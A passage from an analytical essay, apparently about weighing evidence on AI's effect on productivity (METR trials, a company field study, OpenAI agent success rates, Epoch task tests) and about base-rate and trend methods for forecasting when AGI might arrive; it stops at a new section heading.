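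METR doesn't trust these numbers, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. A cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made these problems worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

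This selection effect hides successes, and it can be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI cuts the time by 5% on seven of them and by 90% on the other three. If the developer withholds those three, the trial will show a saving of 5%, when the true figure is about 30%. METR therefore considers its estimate a likely lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. That fits METR's explanation, though 12% is still far below the threefold gains in the survey.

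The 19% slowdown that some sceptics still cite is out of date as a measure of AI's current effect, but the follow-up can't support a claim of large gains either. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the change.

### Twice as much code

Companies' records cover far more work than a trial can, but they mostly measure activity. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double each engineer's output within a year. Output meant the number of code changes that the company adopted. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

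The company reached its target. Developers proposed an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109%. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 46% gain. Two other methods, which compare each new user only with developers who had not yet started using the tools, gave gains of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level.

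The true effect could also be higher than 1.46. The subtraction removes anything that affected everyone in the same month, including benefits of AI that reached people who didn't use the tools. He and colleagues think the two lower estimates miss part of an effect that grows with use. Still, the study doesn't establish that AI doubled output, a claim based on the raw figures.

The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. The researchers regard the company as an unusually favourable place for AI because it put no limit on the use of the tools, so they treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

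The share of code changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is good news, but the review process changed over the same period. The proportion of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the proportion reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers also approved changes without comment more often. Problems that take a year to appear, such as code that nobody at the company understands, would not yet show up as reversals.

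The researchers say that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes. Epoch AI had the same problem when it estimated how much human effort had gone into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or something different, so the hours people would need to reproduce all of the code are an upper bound on the time saved. If AI takes an hour to write a feature that would have taken people a week, but nobody would have spent a week on it, the company gains a feature of modest value but doesn't save a week of work.

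### What OpenAI's agents finish

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often its researchers' AI agents finish the jobs they are given. EconoTimes reports that in October the agents completed, without human help, 46% of jobs that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For jobs of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These large gains over seven months were measured on real work rather than a benchmark.

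Success rates varied widely around the average. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running and serving models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise in the average is not a pure measure of ability. If monitoring were 30% of the work and serving code the other 70%, the overall success rate would be 41%. Swapping those shares would raise it to 63% with no improvement in the agents. Changes in assignments could also make progress look slower than it was, because people tend to hand over harder jobs as they come to trust a tool.

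OpenAI's researchers clearly value the agents. In answer to a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents. It is much harder to establish how much the agents speed up research. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but that the available computing power had also grown substantially, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

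### Naam's factor of 33

Three days after OpenAI's report, the technology writer and investor Ramez Naam used it in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) to criticize the charts behind many forecasts. He took models' scores on the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, and converted them to METR-style time horizons at 80% success. He then compared these horizons with the length of job that agents finish 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark-derived horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The AI 2027 scenario differed from both companies' figures by a factor of more than 110.

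Naam also puts the benchmark-derived horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon. That makes the internal horizon about 12 minutes. He adds that the internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasters predict in their charts.

The 12 minutes looks shocking beside a 46% success rate on jobs of two to four hours, but the two are consistent. A logistic curve like METR's, drawn through the middle of each of the two bands that EconoTimes reports, gives the following rough results:

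| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, jobs of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, jobs of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The table suggests that Naam's conclusion about growth depends on his choice of threshold. The 80% horizon hardly moved, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is between METR's original estimate of seven months and its recent estimate of under four. Agents at OpenAI seem to have improved mostly on long jobs while still failing some short ones. However, two points are a poor basis for a curve, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the bands.

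Part of the gap in level comes from different ways of counting hours. METR counts the hours newcomers need, and they can take five to 18 times as long as people who know the project. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know their code, this alone could explain much of a 33-fold gap. OpenAI also doesn't count a job as a success if a researcher stepped in even once, however well it turned out.

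One of the three reader objections Naam lists is that ECI may be the wrong index. This has some merit, because the index mixes abilities that don't always rise together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On a version restricted to software engineering, Astra has 164 and Fable 167. Converting from the general index could therefore overstate the software ability of OpenAI's models because they are good at mathematics. METR's own measurement, which doesn't rely on the conversion, put GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours. If the usual factor of five holds, its 80% horizon would be a little over two hours. That is 11 times the internal 12 minutes, a smaller gap than Naam's but still a big one.

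Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so data from those two companies would leave out the best systems. This could explain part of the factor of 133, which comes from comparing the best models anywhere with OpenAI's agents, but not the factor of 33, which comes from comparing benchmark and workplace results for the same models. Naam is right to complain that Anthropic has not published comparable figures.

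The last objection is that some of the jobs were impossible, perhaps because the instructions were wrong or the idea could never have worked. No agent can reach 80% if more than a fifth of its jobs are impossible. Even carefully prepared tests contain such tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, were broken. If a fifth of OpenAI's internal jobs were impossible, the same two-point calculation would raise October's 80% horizon on the remaining jobs from 16 minutes to about 44, which would shrink the gap by a factor of less than three. The best check would be to give people a sample of the same jobs and see how many they finish.

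Naam is right that a benchmark horizon doesn't show how long a job an employer can delegate without checking the work. His stronger claim, that real progress is much slower than the charts imply, is less well supported. It holds for OpenAI's agents at an 80% success rate, based on a few months of data, but apparently fails at 50%.

### Research and office work

Epoch AI asked in 2025 why AI had not taken over email, since most emails take a person only a few minutes and AI can write a decent one in seconds. It answered that writing is a small part of the work. Replying to a message about a possible job requires knowing whether the recipient is interested and when they are free, and following up on a conversation requires knowing what people said in it. Benchmark tasks come with all the information needed to do them, whereas office work depends on information that nobody has written down.

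In October 2026 Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards it applies to people. The models had to find the relevant background themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

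Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are roughly level on ECI. Models with similar scores on a broad index can therefore perform quite differently at work, and the gap also supports the suspicion that Anthropic's models are ahead in practice. On the research tasks, models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to check itself.

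Epoch is one small research organisation, so its tasks are not a sample of office work in general. The finding that no task met the standard also rests on a strict test. A report that meets 82% of the criteria may save an editor hours, but an employer can't send it out unread.

CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, set a harder problem in July. It gave agents two research questions that human researchers had answered in unpublished work, and asked those researchers to judge the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. A second model and set of tools failed in the same ways. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) adds that the project's members had recorded their predictions before the agents started, which makes it harder for them to claim afterwards that they expected the result. Two papers are a very small sample, though.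 Referees also reject most papers by people, and researchers who have spent months on a question may be hard on anyone who approaches it differently.

Agents do much better at research when they have a score to improve. The AI company Prime Intellect asked them to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, starting from a method that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap between the starting method and the human record, and Claude Opus 5 closed 54%. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method. Because they could measure the step count, they could try one known technique after another and keep what worked. The CRUX agents instead had to persuade an expert that they had learned something.

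Success rates on freelance work are also low but rising fast. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete online projects from start to finish, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 464* that the best system's success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. The best system still failed on about five projects in six, but the top success rate had risen more than sixfold in nine months, so quoting only one of these facts would mislead readers.

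### Ranking the evidence

The kinds of evidence below run roughly from weakest to strongest as support for a claim that AI makes people more productive.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One user's story | That a result is possible | How often it happens |
| A survey of users | Who uses AI, and whether they value it | The size of the gain |
| Counts of code, experiments or agent hours | How much activity has changed | Whether AI caused the change, and what the extra activity is worth |
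| A benchmark | Which system is better at the same tasks, and how fast systems improve | How well they do with missing information or unclear goals |
| Real jobs marked by professionals | Whether the work is good enough to use | How much time it saves, and whether other workplaces would get the same result |
| A field study with a comparison group | Roughly how much AI changed output in a real organisation | Whether the people who chose to use AI differed from the rest |
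| A randomised trial | The effect of AI on those people, with those tasks and tools | Whether the effect holds elsewhere or for newer models |

A field study can be better evidence than a randomized trial. METR's late-2025 trial used random assignment, but so many developers avoided working without AI that the field study by He and colleagues is probably the better guide to that period. A decent field study of a current model may also be a better guide to next year than a careful trial of an old one.

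Trials will get harder to run as fewer people agree to work without AI. METR is considering short, intensive experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same fixed tasks, so that nobody can leave out the tasks AI does best. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI throughout, instead of assigning task by task. That would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but the keenest AI users would be even less likely to sign up.

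## Choosing a base rate

To estimate how likely AI is to do most office work by 2036, a forecaster needs a base rate, because even a perfect measurement of what AI does at work today would not be enough. The standard advice is to find a base rate before considering what makes the present case special.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed that advice in the 1970s. Kahneman illustrated it with a textbook that he and a team were writing for Israeli schools. Everyone on the team guessed that the job would take about two years. Kahneman then asked one member, an expert on school curricula, how long similar teams had needed. The expert replied that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He had already known this when he made his own guess. The book took eight years to finish. Kahneman called an estimate from the team's own plans the *inside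 view* and an estimate from other teams' results the *outside view*.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called *reference-class forecasting*. A planner budgeting for a railway works out how far finished railways ran over budget. If the typical overrun was 40%, the planner raises a £1 billion budget to £1.4 billion before considering reasons this railway might differ.

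For AI, the forecaster lists several candidate reference classes, calculates a rate for each, weights the rates by relevance and data quality, and adjusts for what is known about the present case. Each step takes more judgement than it does for railways, because there are no completed examples of AGI to draw on.

### Seventy years without success

The simplest reference class is the history of AI research. The field traditionally dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so researchers have worked for 70 years without producing AGI. Dividing successes by years gives a yearly chance of zero, which can't be right, since the same method would rule out anything that has not happened yet.

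The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a better rule. Suppose that each year has the same unknown chance of success, and that at the start every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* years, the chance of success in the next year is:

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no successes in 70 years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. For the next ten years, the forecaster multiplies the yearly chances of failure, 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81. The chance of at least one success is therefore 10/81, or 12%.

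The ten-year figure changes little if we count in months (12.5%) or decades (11%) instead of years.

The rule does much worse at the beginning of the record. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) points out that in 1956 the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have given much lower figures. The rule is still too optimistic after 70 failures, because it started far too high and only the failures lower its estimate.

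### Davidson's alternative

Davidson replaces Laplace's 50% with a lower chance of success in the first year, 1/*N*. In the simplest version of his method, the chance of success within the next *k* years, after *n* years of failure, is:

*k* / (*N* + *n* + *k* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case where *N* is 2. With a larger *N*, failure lowers the estimate less, because someone who expected a long search from the start learns little from 70 unsuccessful years. Over those years, Laplace's rule lowers the yearly chance of success from 1/2 to 1/72, while an *N* of 300 lowers it only from 1/300 to 1/370.

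To choose *N*, Davidson compared four reference classes:

| Reference class | Yearly chance of success | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1 in 3,000; conservative estimate 1 in 300, optimistic estimate 1 in 50 | Most informative |
| High-impact technology that such a field was trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, perhaps below 1 in 300 | Weakly informative |
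| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least. The class Davidson trusts most contains 11 successful projects, with a median duration of 75 years. He lowered his conservative estimate because a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed. He settled on 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and called all four arguments fairly weak.

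Applying his formula after 70 years of failure gives these results:

| Chance of success in the first year | AGI in the next year | AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Calendar years also measure effort poorly, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total researcher-years devoted to AI as one trial. This would give about four trials a year if the total grew by 4.3% a year, as in a typical research field, but he estimated AI's growth at about 11%, which gives ten or eleven. The change raised his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036, as of 2020, from 4% to 8%. The rise was not proportional to the number of trials because faster growth also means that more trials have already failed. The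 same calculation for the ten years from 2026 gives about 5%.

Davidson then counted each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system as one trial. A year in which that amount rises tenfold contains 231 trials, while a year in which it rises by 10% contains about ten. The central estimate for 2036 rose to 15%, partly because he gave weight to a later starting date, which excludes many early failures.

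Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, and plausible choices produced estimates from 1% to 18%. He gave 30% of the initial weight to each way of counting and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He says he set these weights by intuition.

Nobody can observe the chance that AGI would arrive in the first year of research, but people can argue sensibly about what a given value implies. A first-year chance of 1 in 300, for example, implies a 25% chance of AGI within the first 100 years of research. This answers the objection of a commenter quoted in *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, who called the semi-informative priors method useless because there was never a "first trial" with a sensible probability.

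The more serious limitation is that Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because AI systems were then far from AGI, but in 2026 it probably makes them too low.

### Technologies that leap ahead of their trend

Some forecasts depend on AI suddenly improving much faster than before. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured how often other technologies had done this, expressing each leap in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a machine produced 600 units five years ago and output was growing by two units a year. If a new design now produces 800 units, 100 years of progress have arrived in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

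AI Impacts called a leap large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was worth about 2,000 years of progress in message speed, and nuclear weapons were worth about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. Of the 38 trends AI Impacts examined, 12 (32%) had at least one large leap that clearly departed from the earlier trend.

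That 32% is too high for a randomly chosen technology, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain leaps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* started from a list of 50 technologies and found big discontinuities in 12. It offers a guess that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. That would be four in 50, or 8%, and the paper suggests that even this is too high.

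Both percentages also cover long stretches of history, while a forecast usually covers a few years. AI Impacts found about 0.001 large, clear leaps per trend per year, or roughly a 1% chance per trend in a decade. Using 32% as the chance of a leap in AI by 2036 would be wrong because the figure covers a much longer period and comes from a biased sample.

The count also depends on how the researcher models the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing faster than exponentially.

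Within AI, the group found no leap of even ten years in the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none in 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet won a major competition, although that comparison had only two earlier years of data. More recent jumps are also small on this scale. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, its rise between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 amounted to nine months of progress in less than three months, a leap of about half a year.

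The rarity of leaps is therefore a weak argument against forecasts of fast progress. The trend in AI is already steep, so AI can improve very quickly without departing from it. If anything, AI Impacts' results support forecasts that the trend will continue. They count against forecasts that decades of progress will arrive overnight, and equally against forecasts of a sudden stop that give no reason for it, although AI Impacts did not study stops.

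### The decades that technologies take to spread

Forecasts about jobs and economic growth need a different reference class. The usual example is electricity, which took from the 1880s to the 1920s to make factories more productive, while owners redesigned their buildings and workflows around electric motors. Computers followed a similar course. Businesses were buying them in the 1950s, but in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s.

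Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for putting AI in this class. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and expects its effects to be profound but slow. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the essay, describes its four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms start using the products, and organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them. Each stage can only go so fast, and a better model mostly speeds up the first. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan wrote that AI's transformative effects would unfold "over decades."

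A new model, however impressive, is therefore little evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as normal technology. They had never predicted that AI would stop improving, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they were puzzled that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had led many readers to accept their view.

The essay's best evidence is the gap between having access to AI and using it. It cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Hours are clearly a better measure than the number of users for a forecast about productivity, since someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a month counts as a user, although *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply by the Substack writer oliviahelens, objects to measuring use this way. The main problem with the figure is that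 it dates from 2024.

Narayanan and Kapoor also report that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. They take this as a sign of slow diffusion, but add that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Hardly anyone had to learn anything or reorganise their work for that to happen, so at least this barrier was a matter of product design, and OpenAI removed it in a single release.

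Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that people have adopted AI faster than most technologies in history, and that adoption has been getting faster from one technology to the next. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the popular chart of ChatGPT's first two months of growth compares ChatGPT with the wrong products, such as Instagram, which was of little use until a person's friends had joined, and Netflix, which required a subscription. They also note that ChatGPT apparently needed another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. That slowdown did not last, and more than a billion people now use AI, but they are still right on their central point that two months is too short for a hospital or a bank to change how it works.

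Economic data have mostly fitted the slow-diffusion view so far. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) cited the journalist Derek Thompson's summary in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, which described average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Axios reported that growth then reached an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, but consumer spending and investment in building AI drove the upward revision to that figure. Spending on data centres raises GDP even if using them makes no one more productive.

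However, these data would look much the same if a rapid effect were two years away. Oliviahelens similarly argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a gradual start does not show that AI belongs with earlier technologies.

The strongest reason to expect a difference is that AI could speed up its own adoption. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, or use the same screens as employees, while an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further and predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will be so capable that today's estimates of what AI can't do will no longer matter.

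Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main obstacles lie outside the technology. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from the delay is well known, and a more capable computer would not by itself change that. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

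Both sides are probably right about different obstacles. AI can shorten the work of building products and connecting systems, but it can do much less about licensing rules, liability and the time people take to trust a new tool. Adoption should therefore speed up most in lightly regulated work that customers can easily check, such as software. The software company studied by He and colleagues is a favourable case, but it had already handed much of its code review to AI. Factories took decades to carry out that kind of reorganisation.

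Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast also needs a clearer criterion. They expect the world of 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025", but decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think such scenarios are meaningful only to people who share the AI 2027 group's assumptions. A critic could fairly ask how large an effect AI would need to have, and by what date, to persuade them that it was spreading faster than electricity did.

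### Which class does AI belong to?

Every event belongs to many classes, and those classes can have very different base rates. A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs with 60-year-olds, with smokers and with marathon runners, and an insurer would charge each group a different premium. Narrowing the class to people who share all three traits helps until there are too few of them to give a reliable rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the *reference-class problem*, and no formula solves it.

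The problem is worse for AI because people who choose a reference class usually know which answer it will give. A commenter in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* complained that anyone can draw any conclusion from history by "cherry-picking the technology". For example, an enthusiast can cite the smartphone and a sceptic nuclear fusion. Writing down the classes before calculating the rates helps, as does publishing all the results instead of the most convenient one. Davidson published all his results, so readers can see that his estimates range from 1% to 18%.

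Some of the apparent conflict comes from applying one reference class to several different events. The history of electricity is useful for forecasting when AI will raise productivity across the economy, but it is a poor guide to next year's AI test scores. The best reference class for those scores is probably AI's own recent record.

METR's measurements have followed an exponential trend for about seven years. If each year counts as a success, Laplace's rule gives an 89% chance (8/9) that the trend continues for one more year and a 44% chance (8/18) that it continues for ten more years. These figures leave out everything else people know about AI, but they show why a short record supports a one-year forecast much better than a ten-year one.

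Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, argues in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people now use "outside view" for many unrelated methods, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models, and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. By his rough estimate, only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. He found that people had described the same forecasting model, by Ajeya Cotra, as both an inside view and an outside view. Kahneman's research supports using statistics from similar cases. Calling a feeling that AGI sounds too strange "the outside view" makes it sound scientific, although that research doesn't support it.

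Kokotajlo recommends dropping the term and naming the method instead. One reviewer of his post thought this went too far, since many useful words are misused, and preferred to ask people what they mean. Another reader kept the distinction because it separates reasoning based on patterns from reasoning about mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's advice "very sensible" but stood by his own. For a published forecast, his advice is better because readers usually can't ask the author to explain.

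Kokotajlo also accepts a stricter standard for the methods that remain. A proper reference class should have many cases that closely resemble the one in question, and anything looser is an analogy. He cites Davidson's report as a genuine use of reference classes, but some of its classes barely meet that standard. The class of technologies that transformed society has about two members, and Davidson says possibly none had an impact comparable to AGI's.

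### When evidence should outweigh the base rate

A base rate is only a starting point, and the *likelihood ratio* determines how far a piece of evidence should move it. This is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The calculation is simplest with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving within ten years, as Davidson's count of researcher-years suggests, and then considers the wave of mathematical results in 2026. Perhaps such a wave had a 60% chance of happening by now if AGI is less than ten years away, and a 10% chance if it is further off. The likelihood ratio is then 6, which raises the odds from 1:19 to 6:19 and the probability from 5% to 6/25, or 24%.

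The 60% and 10% are illustrations, and another forecaster might choose a ratio of 3, which gives 14%, or 12, which gives 39%. The result also depends on the starting probability. With a ratio of 6, Laplace's 12% becomes 46%, while the 2.6% from Davidson's count of calendar years becomes 14%, so two people who agree about the new evidence can still differ by a factor of three in their forecasts.

Multiplying in this way is correct only if each piece of evidence adds new information. Three lists of open problems, chosen in different ways, all show rapid progress in mathematics. If the forecaster treats them as independent evidence, each with a ratio of 6, the probability rises from 5% to 24%, then 65%, then 92%. But OpenAI's October release contributed to the progress on more than one list, so the forecaster has counted much of the same evidence more than once.

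Forecasters can fix this by asking how surprising the second list would be to someone who already knew about the first. Whether AGI was near or far, the second list would not surprise that person much, so its likelihood ratio should be close to 1. A ratio of 1.2 would raise the probability from 24% to only 27%.

Overlapping evidence is harder to notice when it comes from different kinds of source. Sarma and colleagues observe that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and they argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. Agreement does strengthen it, but by less than three separate discoveries would, because the experts and the traders have read about the same new models. A forecaster can also double-count evidence that is already included in the starting estimate. Davidson's computing-power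 estimate, for example, already accounts for fast growth in computing power, so a forecaster who starts from it can't use that growth again as a reason to raise the estimate.

The same calculation should include evidence against the claim. Epoch AI tested six models in November, and none met its standard for an employee on any task. If that result is 0.7 times as likely when AGI is near as when it is far away, the probability falls from 24% to 18%. A sceptic who stays at 5% whatever happens is treating every likelihood ratio as 1, even for results the sceptic would have called impossible a year earlier.

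A base rate can be out of date. Davidson's figure of 1 in 170 a year for mathematical conjectures came from a long period when people worked on them without much help from AI. At that rate, about one problem on a list of 100 would be solved every 20 months, but 32 of the 100 most-mentioned problems were solved in six months of 2026. The figure still describes how quickly mathematicians used to solve conjectures, but it is no longer a sensible starting point for a conjecture that an AI company is about to try.

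## Testing an extrapolation or a forecasting model

When a base rate is out of date, forecasters usually extend a recent trend instead, as Shumer did when he went from five-hour tasks to month-long projects. If a time horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait is:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target / starting point)

METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, 13.9 times as long, so reaching it would take 3.8 doublings. At METR's recent rate of 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon should reach a working month after about 14 months, in spring 2027. At the original rate of seven months per doubling, it would take 27 months, until spring 2028.

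The starting point is uncertain too. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which changes the wait a great deal:

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 14 months | 27 months |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |

The dates run from July 2026, which has already passed, to the beginning of 2029. Choosing different tasks can move the starting point even further. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on programming jobs that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen jobs inside AI companies. A factor of 20 would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of 240 hours, already more than a month of work. A horizon 2.5 times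 shorter would delay the date by five to nine months.

All of these dates assume that the doubling time stays constant, and a good fit to past data can't show that it will. Forecasters can test the assumption by fitting other plausible curves and by changing uncertain inputs to see how far the date moves. They can also run an *out-of-sample test*, which checks a model against data that wasn't used to fit it. They should say in advance what result would make them abandon the model.

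### A curve that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an alternative, S-shaped curve to METR's data on the 15 leading models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was released in November 2025. Such a curve rises faster and faster up to an inflection point, then slows towards a ceiling. METR had reported that the inflection point would be far in the future, but Ge and colleagues' fit put it at 6 June 2025.

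Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favours the S-curve because they measured errors in minutes, while METR had fitted its curve to logarithms. With squared errors in minutes, missing a two-hour horizon by half an hour counts 900 times as much as missing a two-minute horizon by one minute, although the second miss is proportionally larger. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested their curve on the same data they fitted it to. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

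The simple S-curve failed its first out-of-sample test. An S-curve of this kind is symmetric, so its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so if the curve passes close to GPT-5, its ceiling is at most about four and a half hours. METR later estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out four days before the paper, and even the bottom of that estimate's interval is above the ceiling. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, found that Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 had also kept to the fast trend that began in 2024.

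METR's original exponential also did badly, but its prediction was too low. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute time horizon in February 2025, a doubling every 207 days predicts about three hours for Opus 4.6. METR's 2025 paper also gave a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025 alone, based on only a few models, and that rate predicts about nine hours. METR changed its set of tasks in between, so this is a rough test. The steeper trend was the better predictor, although it was reasonable in 2025 to be cautious about a trend that covered such a short period.

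Ge and colleagues also built a more elaborate model that multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI model's basic ability and one for the gains from training it to reason step by step. They prove that a product of several S-curves can look exponential for as long as new ones keep starting. This is useful because it means METR's trend will continue only if new methods take over as old ones run out. But a product of only two S-curves has to level off eventually, so they assumed the plateau rather than finding it in the data.

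That model puts the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026 and departs from METR's exponential only from July, so earlier data couldn't refute it. After June, neither of its two factors can more than double, so the horizon can't grow more than fourfold. At METR's recent pace of tenfold a year, the horizon would quadruple in about seven months. METR's November finding of continued exponential growth already counts against the model, and a horizon in early 2027 more than four times its June level would rule it out.

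### How AI 2027 reached its date

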